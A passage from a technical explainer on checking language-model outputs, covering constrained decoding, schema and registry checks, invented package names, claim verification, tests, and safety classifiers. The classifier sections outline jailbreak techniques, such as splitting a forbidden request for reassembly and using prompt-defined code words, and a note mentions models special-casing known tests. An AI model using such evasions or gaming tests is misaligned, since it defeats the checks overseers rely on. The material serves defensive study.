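q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s)     if s + t can still become a valid text
q(t | s) = 0                   otherwise

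Z(s) = the sum of p(u | s) over all permitted tokens u
```

After every step, the text can still be completed validly, and the model can end it only when it is valid, so a finished text always satisfies the grammar. But a length limit like the one in AISVS can leave the text unfinished, by stopping the model halfway through a record with a bracket still open.

Masking can also change the content, and it does so in two ways. The first would occur even with perfect mathematics. Suppose a customer asks for a refund without giving a reason, and the model, left to itself, would fill in the `reason` field like this:

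```
              model alone    after masking
"unclear"        0.90            0
"damaged"        0.06            0.60
"late"           0.04            0.40
"lost"           0               0
```

The program receives "damaged" or "late" and cannot tell that the model would most likely have written something else if the schema had allowed it. Adding a value such as "unknown" to the schema fixes this by giving the model a valid way to leave the question open.

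The second distortion arises because the tool looks only one token ahead. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar for strings of five binary digits. A string that starts with 1 may continue in any way, which gives 16 valid strings, but one that starts with 0 must be 00000. Suppose the model assigns every five-digit string the same probability. The string 00000 should then make up one in 17 valid outputs. With masking it comes up half the time, because the model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at the first step and the grammar forces every digit after a 0.

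*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the formula that would correct this. Let h(*s*) be the probability that the model, without any masking, would go on from *s* to a valid text:

```
correct(t | s) = p(t | s) × h(s + t) / h(s)
```

In the example, half of all unmasked strings start with 0, and one in 16 of those is valid. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore (1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32), or 1/17. For a real schema, h depends on every possible continuation, so a program cannot calculate it exactly in a reasonable time.

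Researchers have tried several solutions to this problem. A program can let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs, which keeps the valid ones in the right proportions but may take very many attempts. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate h from information that the masking tool already keeps about its position in the grammar. By a standard measure, the results were on average roughly four to five times closer to the correct probabilities than with masking alone, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long. An earlier method based on repeated sampling was up to 20 times slower than masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself while the constraint is active, rewarding good complete outputs so that the model's step-by-step choices improve.

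### Coverage and quality

The guarantee also depends on whether the tool has translated the schema correctly. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested this on a collection of almost 10,000 real schemas from sources such as GitHub and configuration files for the Kubernetes system. They recorded how many schemas each tool accepted, and for how many it then produced a valid output. Their results for small schemas (10 to 30 fields) and large ones (100 to 500 fields) were:

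| Tool | Small: accepted | Small: valid output | Large: accepted | Large: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service rejected most schemas, but its output nearly always conformed to those it accepted. Its figures are not strictly comparable with the others because it ran its own model, while the rest used a very small one with a billion parameters. Outlines mostly ran out of time. Each tool had 40 seconds to prepare a schema and another 40 to generate the output. The numbers date from January 2025, so the ranking may well have changed.

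Some tools accept a schema but enforce only part of it, which is worse than rejecting it. Geng and colleagues ran four of the tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories. XGrammar allowed invalid records in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. A program should therefore run an ordinary schema validator on the finished output even if it uses constrained decoding. The check takes almost no time, and it also catches records that a length limit has cut short.

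Researchers disagree about how much masking harms the content. One group reported in 2024 that strict formats weaken a model's reasoning, and a developer of one of the tools replied that poor prompts had caused the drop. Geng and colleagues repeated the disputed tasks with a model of eight billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 80.1% right without constraints and between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the tool. On two other reasoning tasks, the constrained results were equal or up to 3.3 percentage points better. The required record put a free-text reasoning field before the answer field, which probably helped because the model could work out the problem before the constraint had much effect. The results provide little evidence about schemas that require the answer straight away.

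Constrained decoding can save time. When the grammar permits only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, a tool can insert it without running the model. On one group of schemas, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model.

Output that satisfies a schema can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models by giving each a text, a question and a schema, and comparing every value in the resulting record with a known answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases, but got 79.8% of the values right and returned a completely correct record 46.9% of the time. The best model for each kind of material got 83.0% of values right on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from scanned documents and other page images, and 23.7% on meeting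 transcripts, which are much longer.

The scoring is strict. A model gets no credit for writing "United States" where the answer is "American", or for listing the right items in the wrong order, so some answers marked wrong would do no harm in practice. The researchers also work for a company whose model is in the ranking, although it came sixth. Still, the gap between valid and correct outputs is too wide to be due to strict scoring alone. In one of their examples, a source supports "country music artist" and a model writes "American country music artist". No schema could catch the addition, because it has the right type and is in the right field.

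### Catching a wrong refund

Ann Lee, customer 1047 of the shop with the refund schema, writes that the kettle in order 88213 arrived broken. It cost €45. The shop lets its software refund up to €100 without a person's approval. The model returns:

```
{
  "order_id": "88213",
  "customer_id": "1074",
  "amount_cents": 45000,
  "reason": "damaged"
}
```

The model has swapped two digits in the customer number and added a zero to the amount, so the order would pay €450 to a stranger. The checks give these results:

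| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is it valid JSON? | Pass |
| Does it satisfy the schema? | Pass |
| Does customer 1074 exist? | Pass |
| Does order 88213 belong to customer 1074? | **Fail**: it belongs to 1047 |
| Is the amount within the €100 limit? | **Fail**: €450 |
| Is the amount no more than the customer paid? | **Fail**: the kettle cost €45 |

The existence check passes because the shop happens to have a customer with that number. The program finds the fault only when it compares two fields with the shop's records of who ordered what. The last two checks overlap here but catch different mistakes in other cases. For example, a refund of €90 for the kettle is within the limit but twice the price.

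Some consistency checks need no outside data if the record contains the same information twice. If the schema also required a quantity and a unit price, the program could multiply them and compare the result with the total. This would catch an error in a single field, but not a case where the model misread the price and then correctly calculated the total from it.

Limits such as the €100 limit on refunds belong in a separate check that can fail visibly. Writing the limit into the schema as a maximum works when the output is checked after generation, but with constrained decoding it can hide a refund that exceeds the limit. Suppose a customer is owed €250 and the model starts to write the amount in cents, 25000. After the digits 2500, another zero would exceed the maximum of 10000, so the tool blocks it and the number ends there. The shop refunds €25, every check on the limit passes, and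 nobody learns that the case needed a person's approval.

Better still, if Ann has logged in, the program already has her customer number and can add it to the order itself, so the model need not write it. Each field the program fills in from a trusted record is one less to check.

A record that passes every check may still be wrong. If Ann had also ordered a lamp for €45, the model could name the lamp order by mistake, and the record would still pass the checks on customer, amount and limit. Only comparing the record with her e-mail would reveal the error.

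### Rules for robot programs

Rules can check a surprising amount where a company has strict conventions. For *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) worked on robot arm programs with AKE Technologies, a company that builds production systems. The programs are in RAPID, a language used by the robot maker ABB, and little RAPID code is public. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters, to make three kinds of change to existing movement routines. The simplest was to change one argument, such as the speed. The second was to add an instruction that moves the arm to a point a set distance from a known position. The third was to rewrite a whole routine so that the arm moved in the opposite direction.

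The validator takes the original routine, the request and the new routine, and checks that the requested change was made and that everything else stayed the same. It also checks that the new routine follows the company's conventions on names, default values and the first instruction of a routine. For reversed routines, it checks special cases such as the extra movement the arm needs when it leaves its home position.

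The model produced ten versions for each of 1,720 routines. With prompts in English, the results were:

| Task | At least one of ten versions passed | All ten passed |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument | 99.36% | 74.13% |
| Add an offset | 91.97% | 39.88% |
| Reverse the movement | 83.72% | 52.85% |

Fares and Herbold call the first column "accuracy", which is a generous label because the column describes a system that can try ten times and reliably recognise a good version. Judging by the second column, a developer who took a single version without the validator would get a bad one much more often.

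The figures are also reliable only if the validator is right, because the study defines a correct program as one that passes. The published list of checks for the offset task covers the position and the type of offset, but not the distance. In the paper's illustration, the request specifies 200 along one axis, but the sample answer uses 100. This is probably a slip in the paper, but none of the listed checks would catch the same error in a real program, where it would send the arm to the wrong place.

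Fares and Herbold acknowledge that a team able to write rules this thorough could, with comparable effort, write a conventional program that makes the changes directly. They argue for the model mainly because it can handle unusual cases in old code that a conventional program would have to address one by one. Which approach is better depends on the task. Checking that a routine has the right form is often easier than producing it, and the advantage grows as the changes become more complicated.

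### Names that do not exist

Existence checks matter most when a model writes code, because of the invented software packages described earlier. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this problem in *We Have a Package for You!*. They collected programming questions from the website Stack Overflow and generated others from the descriptions of popular packages. In response to these questions, 16 models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers extracted package names from the install commands and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then checked the names against lists from PyPI and npm, the public registries for the two languages.

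Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The models invented 205,474 different names, many of them repeatedly. The researchers took 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. 43% of the names appeared in all ten answers and 39% in none. The attack is practical because models keep recommending the same name.

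The best current models still invent packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. That is about the same rate as commercial models in 2024, although the one open model in the group now did as well as the others. Small models do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 35.6% of its Python packages and 49.1% of its Rust packages.

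A misleading question makes the problem worse. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request for help with a non-existent package misled 16 of 17 models. The largest of them supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip. Another model, the most reliable in the study, described a non-existent package for sanitising HTML as a Microsoft library. A developer who followed that advice could install an attacker's code in the part of the program meant to block attacks.

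Churilov's work shows that looking up a package name can easily give the wrong result. Earlier versions of the study used old package lists, so they counted some newer packages as invented. They also confused the two names that a Python package can have. For instance, programmers install the image library Pillow under that name but write `import PIL` to use it. Correcting such mistakes lowered every model's rate of invented packages by about a fifth. The final version queried each registry in two different ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four answers agreed. It classed names with unclear results as "unknown". A program that checks packages needs this category too, or it will treat a brief registry outage as proof that a package does not exist.

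A successful lookup proves even less because an attacker may already have registered the name, which is why Spracklen and colleagues call simple lookups ineffective. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) became real packages within about six months, and at least one of these contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had previously used for malware. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined a lookup with a classifier that scores a package by its name and registry details. Half of the names their system flagged belonged to existing packages, mostly poor imitations of well-known projects, and the lookup alone would have passed them all.

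*PackMonitor* (2026) uses constrained decoding to check package names while the model writes them. This can prevent invented names, but it is only as reliable as its package list, and masking may replace an invented name with a real package that does something else. For a company, a list of packages approved by its own staff is safer than the full registry, although it excludes some good packages that developers then have to request.

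### Claims in free text

A program can easily check a package name because it can extract the name exactly and compare it with a definite list, but it can do neither with the claims in an ordinary sentence. Suppose the shop's chatbot writes to Ann, "Your kettle has a two-year guarantee, which also covers the cable." To check this against the shop's terms, a program has to split the sentence into separate claims, find the passage that deals with each one, and judge whether the passage supports it. Each step can go wrong, and the last is the hardest to reduce to a rule.

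In *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models*, Scotti, Keim and colleagues (2025) distinguish factual statements, which are true of the world, from faithful ones, which agree with the material the model received. They note that a grammar can enforce structure. Giving the model better sources or asking it to reason in steps makes errors less likely, but guarantees neither factuality nor faithfulness.

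A source check mainly tests whether an answer is faithful to its sources. A faithful answer can still be false if the shop's terms are out of date or an attacker has planted a page among the sources.

Comparing words does not show whether a passage supports a claim. Singh and colleagues use word overlap as a secondary score for short values, and it gives "American film director" partial credit when the answer is "American". It can fail badly on full sentences, because "The guarantee covers the cable" and "The guarantee does not cover the cable" share most of their words but contradict each other. Programs therefore usually give the claim and the passage to a model and ask whether the passage supports the claim. That model can make the same kinds of mistake as the model that wrote the claim.

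Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented package names and asked whether each was valid. Three recognised their own inventions with over 75% accuracy, while the fourth accepted nearly every name. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. A registry lookup can establish whether a package exists without any guessing, but most sentences have no comparable registry to be checked against.

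Human reviewers miss errors too. When Singh and colleagues prepared the correct answers for their benchmark, they had people compare the answers with the source texts and used a second model to look for unsupported values. Samples from the largest part of the collection still had an error rate of about 3%, and these were short answers to definite questions. Errors also add up over a long text. A checker that judged 95% of claims correctly, with independent mistakes, would get every claim right in only about 60% of ten-claim answers.

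AISVS's requirements for this problem include estimating how reliable each answer is (level 1) and blocking answers that score below a threshold (level 2). The evidence on packages suggests that this will miss many errors, because models repeat some invented names every time and can give them a high probability. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted models to their most probable tokens, the rate of invented packages rose slightly.

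For high-risk answers, level 3 calls for an additional, independent check, such as a search of trusted sources, fixed rules, a fact-checking tool or agreement with a separate model. For package names, agreement between models is weaker evidence than a look at the registry. The five models in Churilov's study came from four companies, yet all of them invented the same 104 package names. A second model would still catch many errors, since most invented names come from only one or two models.

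At level 1, the standard also requires the references in an answer to come from the system's own record of the documents it retrieved, not from the model. This rules out invented references and takes little work, but it does not show that a cited document supports the sentence next to it. The standard does not require that check until level 3, where the system must trace each claim to a particular passage and flag unsupported claims before the user sees the answer.

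Where possible, it is better to keep facts out of the text the model writes. The shop's program can insert the length of the guarantee from its product database and let the model write only the sentence around it. The number then doesn't need checking against a source, though the sentence could still misstate what the guarantee covers.

### Tests and proofs

Code is easier to check than prose because a program can run it. Suppose a model writes a function that divides a refund between several payment cards. A programmer tests it with 900 cents and three cards, and it passes, returning 300 for each card. With 1,000 cents, the same function might return 333 for each card and lose a cent.

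A test establishes that the code works on one input, and how much that says about other inputs depends on who chose it. The programmer can do better by stating a general property, for example that the parts must add up to the total, and testing it on thousands of random amounts. This would find the missing cent almost immediately. It would still accept a function that charges the whole refund to the first card and nothing to the others, because 1,000, 0 and 0 also add up to 1,000. A second property closes the gap:

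```
sum of the parts = total
largest part − smallest part ≤ 1
```

For whole numbers of cents, the two together determine the answer completely, apart from the order of the parts.

A proof goes further and covers every possible total and number of cards. In a formal proof, each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, so this is one of the few cases where a program can accept a model's work without trusting the model. A person still has to check that the proved statement covers everything the function should do. If the programmer had proved only the first property, the proof would be valid, but the function could still put everything on one card.

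A model that has misunderstood the task will probably write tests that share the misunderstanding, so its code will pass them. It can also write code that treats the known test cases as special cases and fails on other inputs. Hiding some tests from the model helps with both problems, provided that a person has checked what those tests require.

Running code is also the only check here that can do damage. A faulty function may delete files during its test, so programmers run untrusted code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real data. Malware in a package can run during installation, before the first test starts, so a program should compare package names with its approved list before it installs or runs anything.

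## Classifiers that judge whether content is harmful

Developers use output classifiers, models that score a text against a content policy, to judge whether a reply is harassment or gives real help with a weapon. The checks described so far compare an output with something definite, such as a schema, a registry or a source document, but these judgements have no such reference. Lists of forbidden words do badly here because a villain in a novel may use the same words as a real threat, and a polite threat may contain none of them.

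### From a written policy to a verdict

Developers usually build a classifier in three steps and then use it in two more:

1. They write a policy that describes what the service forbids and what it permits.
2. They collect example texts, or have a language model write them, and label each one acceptable or unacceptable.
3. They train a model on the labelled examples.
4. The trained model gives each new output a score between 0 and 1.
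5. The program flags the output if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

If s(x) is the score of output x and t is the threshold, then:

```
verdict(x) = reject    if s(x) ≥ t
verdict(x) = accept    if s(x) < t
```

The threshold determines which mistakes the program makes. Suppose a classifier gives these scores to four replies from the shop's chatbot:

| Reply | Acceptable? | Score |
|---|---|---|
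| "Your kettle will arrive on Tuesday." | Yes | 0.01 |
| "Customers like you are why we can't have nice things." | No | 0.40 |
| "This blender absolutely murders ice." | Yes | 0.55 |
| A threat to come to the customer's house | No | 0.97 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the blender reply and passes the insult. Lowering it to 0.3 catches the insult but still flags the blender reply, and raising it to 0.6 passes both. No threshold gets all four replies right, because one harmless reply scores higher than one harmful reply, and only a better classifier can fix that.

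People in the field often call these classifiers filters. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), for example, surveys "content safety filters". A classifier that only returns a verdict performs validation, but some classifiers also edit the text, which is sanitisation. Users may not notice the difference, because the program often withholds the whole reply after a flag, but developers do, because a score of 0.97 doesn't identify which words to remove.

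### Training on a written constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a well-known example in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give answers its safety training should prevent. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a dangerous field and could therefore help an amateur through a long process such as making a chemical weapon.

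Their policy, which they call a constitution, lists both permitted and forbidden topics. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote questions on these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. The team then added variety by translating and paraphrasing the examples and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. If a new threat appears, they can edit the policy and generate new examples from it.

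One system uses two trained classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. After every token, the reply classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete reply will be harmful, so the program can stop a reply midway.

Anthropic tested two versions. The first was a strict prototype that refused many harmless requests. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team it, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The later version, which was not part of that red-teaming, was practical enough to deploy. In automated tests it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

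Sharma and colleagues also found an error in the software around the classifier that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

### Scoring a reply together with its conversation

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two weaknesses in the earlier design. An attacker can get past the check on the prompt by scattering a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking text and having the model put it back together. An attacker can also define code words in the prompt and have the model reply in them, so that the reply looks innocent to a classifier that receives only the reply.

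These tricks also make the model's answers worse. In a test of two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

The team replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. This made code words much easier to detect, and red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair, because a larger model had to check every reply as the main model wrote it.

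To reduce computation, the team added a smaller classifier that scores every exchange and sends only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to the larger classifier. A false positive at this first stage uses some extra computation but does not by itself cause a refusal, so developers can set the threshold low. Together with other improvements, this cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone. The small classifier still had to run on every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation.

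### Activation probes

The final design replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. As a language model processes a token, it calculates long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score:

```
z = w · a + b
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The formula multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The total *z*, called a logit, can be any number, and the second line converts it into a probability *p* between 0 and 1.

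Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the main model has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to score a reply as the model writes it is harder, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two replies start with the same harmless sentence and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared sentence, since half the examples that contain it have the label "harmful". The team instead gave each token a weight in training that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates it:

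```
weight of token t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z_u) over all tokens u)
```

A token with a logit of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with a logit of −4. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening low with little penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply is penalised heavily. The team also averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not cause a flag. Each change reduced successful attacks, and using both reduced them most.

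On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe missed only slightly more attacks than a full classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which would be a serious drawback if its classifications were final.

Developers have to train a new probe for each model, because the activations of different models have different meanings. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studied how much work this takes, using 20 models and six tasks that included detecting harmful requests and jailbreaks. It measured how often a probe ranks two examples in the wrong order, such as by scoring a harmless one above a harmful one. On the task of recognising false statements, with a million labelled examples, this error fell from 18% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 5.6% for one with 72 billion. The probe for the smallest model needed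 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best result, while the probe for the largest needed only 240. So probes may become more accurate and easier to train as models grow, although the study did not test models larger than 72 billion parameters.

### Combining the scores

In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe screens every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

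```
z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier
```

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −1 (27%). The combined logit is 0.65 (66%), and whether the system refuses depends on the final threshold. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers.

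A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer at least six of eight weapons-related questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
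| Small classifier, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The figures for the final design come from different settings. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it, and none found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on the scores. During that month the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would increase computation by roughly 1% if the company applied it to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

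Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. When the team rebuilt the old design for the comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so much of that drop did not come from the new design. The two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

The security results are encouraging but rest on few events. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but chance would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with two ordinary classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

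### Open classifiers

Using a probe requires access to a model's activations, which most companies that use a model over the internet don't have. Closed models usually come with some safety checks, as François and colleagues note, but developers who run open models often have to add their own. They can download a classifier with open weights and run it separately.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two such classifiers from Astroware AI, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Astroware AI trained them using Anthropic's method but with a much wider policy, which has 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless requests. The current release checks only prompts, so a developer who wants to check replies needs another model. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, for example, check both prompts and replies.

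Astroware compared its models with other open classifiers on seven sets of prompts. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged).

| Classifier | Parameters | Average F1 | Lowest F1 on any set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 70.0 | 54.3 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 12 billion | 75.9 | 51.3 |
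| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 82.9 | 75.2 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 85.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 86.2 | 68.8 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 87.0 | 71.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8 billion | 90.9 | 83.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 4 billion | 92.1 | 84.5 |

Size evidently matters less than training data, since the smallest model in the table beats one more than 30 times larger. The ranking may somewhat overstate how good HaloGuard is. Its two largest leads over the best competitor are on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, and Astroware imitated the style of training examples from those two collections in its own data. It excluded the test examples, but training on a similar style probably helped HaloGuard.

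The smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of acceptable prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger one missed 7.7%, and its false-positive rate is given as 4.7% in the results but 3.5% in the summary. Astroware reviewed 1,420 apparent errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses came from wrong labels in the test sets. However, it judged them by its own policy, so this result is partly due to Astroware and the makers of the test sets defining harm differently.

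### How definitions change the labels

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) measured how much detailed definitions matter for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Most published policies define each category in a sentence or two. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, wrote long definitions. The one for harassment has over 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, so a death threat against a fictional character does not count.

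In one experiment, a model labelled 392 test conversations under six definitions. The choice of definition made little difference for hate speech, but for non-violent crime, the labels from different definitions disagreed on between 21% and 59% of conversations. Because the same model did all the labelling, the disagreement came from the wording of the definitions.

In another comparison, six models labelled ChatGPT conversations from a public collection called WildChat. With a one-paragraph definition of harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47 of every 1,000 conversations about whether harassing content was present. With the long definition, they disagreed on 1.5 of every 1,000. The largest improvement in any comparison was 57-fold. About 9 in 1,000 conversations in Cisco's production traffic count as harassment, so under the short definition the models' disagreements could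 easily outnumber the actual cases.

Language models also applied the long definitions more consistently than people did. Three human annotators disagreed on 30% of the non-violent crime cases, while three models disagreed on 8%. In about 100 similar piracy cases, such as a request to download a copyrighted film for free, three of four annotators did not flag the request, although the definition explicitly covers such requests.

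Consistent labels can still be wrong, because if the policy has a gap, every model that follows it will make the same mistake. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures, so it missed requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. It missed 65% of the harassment that human annotators identified in the test set, and a revised version still missed 48%.

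Berlin and Swanda also give each conversation separate labels for intent and content. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows harmful intent even if the model refuses. A user who asks for a summary of an online discussion may have no harmful intent, but the summary may contain abuse. A chatbot operator who only needs to protect readers can act on the content label alone, while a company's security team may want to know about intent.

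### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when the harm it looks for is rare. Berlin and Swanda put harassment at 0.88% of conversations in Cisco's production traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | Harassing | Not harassing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 836 | 991 | 1,827 |
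| Passed | 44 | 98,129 | 98,173 |
| Total | 880 | 99,120 | 100,000 |

Only 836 of the 1,827 flags are right, or about 46%. In general, if *b* is the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), *r* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

```
share of flags that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

0.0088 × 0.95 / (0.0088 × 0.95 + 0.9912 × 0.01) ≈ 0.46
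```

This problem often doesn't show up in tests, because harmful content makes up a far larger share of tests than of real traffic. If half the examples in a test were harassing, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

The false-positive rate has the largest effect on the share of flags that are correct. With the other figures unchanged, only 14% of flags are correct at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 89% are correct at 0.1%. For 95% to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.044%. A developer can lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the classifier then catches less harassment.

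The share of flags that are correct also depends on how harmful content is defined. If a narrower definition cut the base rate to a tenth, only 8% of flags from the classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. The base rate is probably much lower still for the weapons-related requests that Anthropic's classifiers look for. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous, at most 2% of the refusals counted in the 0.05% refusal rate could be correct.

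A service that automatically deleted every flagged conversation in the example would delete more acceptable conversations than harassing ones. That would do more good than harm only if leaving up a harassing conversation were at least 1.2 times as bad as deleting an acceptable one. Deletion also destroys evidence that the user would need to make a complaint and the developer would need to correct the classifier. Withholding a single reply is milder, since the user can rephrase the question. For questions about weapons, where one dangerous answer that the classifier misses could contribute to many deaths, refusing dozens of harmless questions for each dangerous one may be reasonable.

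The same classifier is much more useful for choosing what to examine further. It narrows 100,000 conversations to 1,827, and nearly half of those are harassing, compared with one in 114 before. A human reviewer or another classifier can then judge those 1,827. If a second classifier had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would keep 794 of the correct flags and only about 10 of the wrong ones, so 99% of the remaining flags would be correct. However, 86 harassing conversations would get through instead of 44. In practice, two classifiers share some mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

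### Over-blocking

Classifiers have strong advantages despite these errors. They can catch harmful replies that the model's own training fails to prevent. In Anthropic's tests, adding them raised the block rate from 14% to over 95%. A company can change its policy and retrain the classifier without retraining the main model. A classifier adds only around 1% to computing, so cost is no longer much of a reason to go without one.

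The most common complaint is that classifiers block too much. A nurse who asks which medicines are dangerous together may be refused because a poisoner could ask the same question. Berlin and Swanda report that customers switch off systems that block too many legitimate conversations.

Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, attribute many unnecessary refusals to classifiers that judge the prompt. A model often answers a risky question with a harmless refusal or warning, but a check on the prompt blocks the question before the model can answer. They instead use the model's activations to predict whether its reply will be harmful. In tests on models that accept both images and text, this greatly reduced unnecessary refusals while catching about as much harm as existing methods. This is a good reason to check the reply, but not to ignore the prompt, because a reply in code words makes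 sense only alongside the prompt that defines them.

Better training examples also reduce false positives. *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds. Some occur near the edge of a policy, such as when a fire investigator asks about arson. To reduce these, Astroware paired each harmful subcategory with a legitimate use of the same vocabulary, so that words like "accelerant" appear in both harmful and harmless examples. Others occur on everyday requests with an odd format or an aggressive tone. For these, it added ordinary requests about school, work and daily life.

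### Uneven errors and disputed policies

An average error rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.7% for 90% of a service's users and 3.7% for the other 10%. The overall rate is 1%, but users in the smaller group are wrongly refused about five times as often as the others.

Language is one source of such differences. In early tests, Astroware's classifier missed harmful prompts considerably more often in translation than in English. To fix this, the developers first added translations of only harmful prompts to the training data, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then added harmless translations too, and the final training data covers 46 languages.

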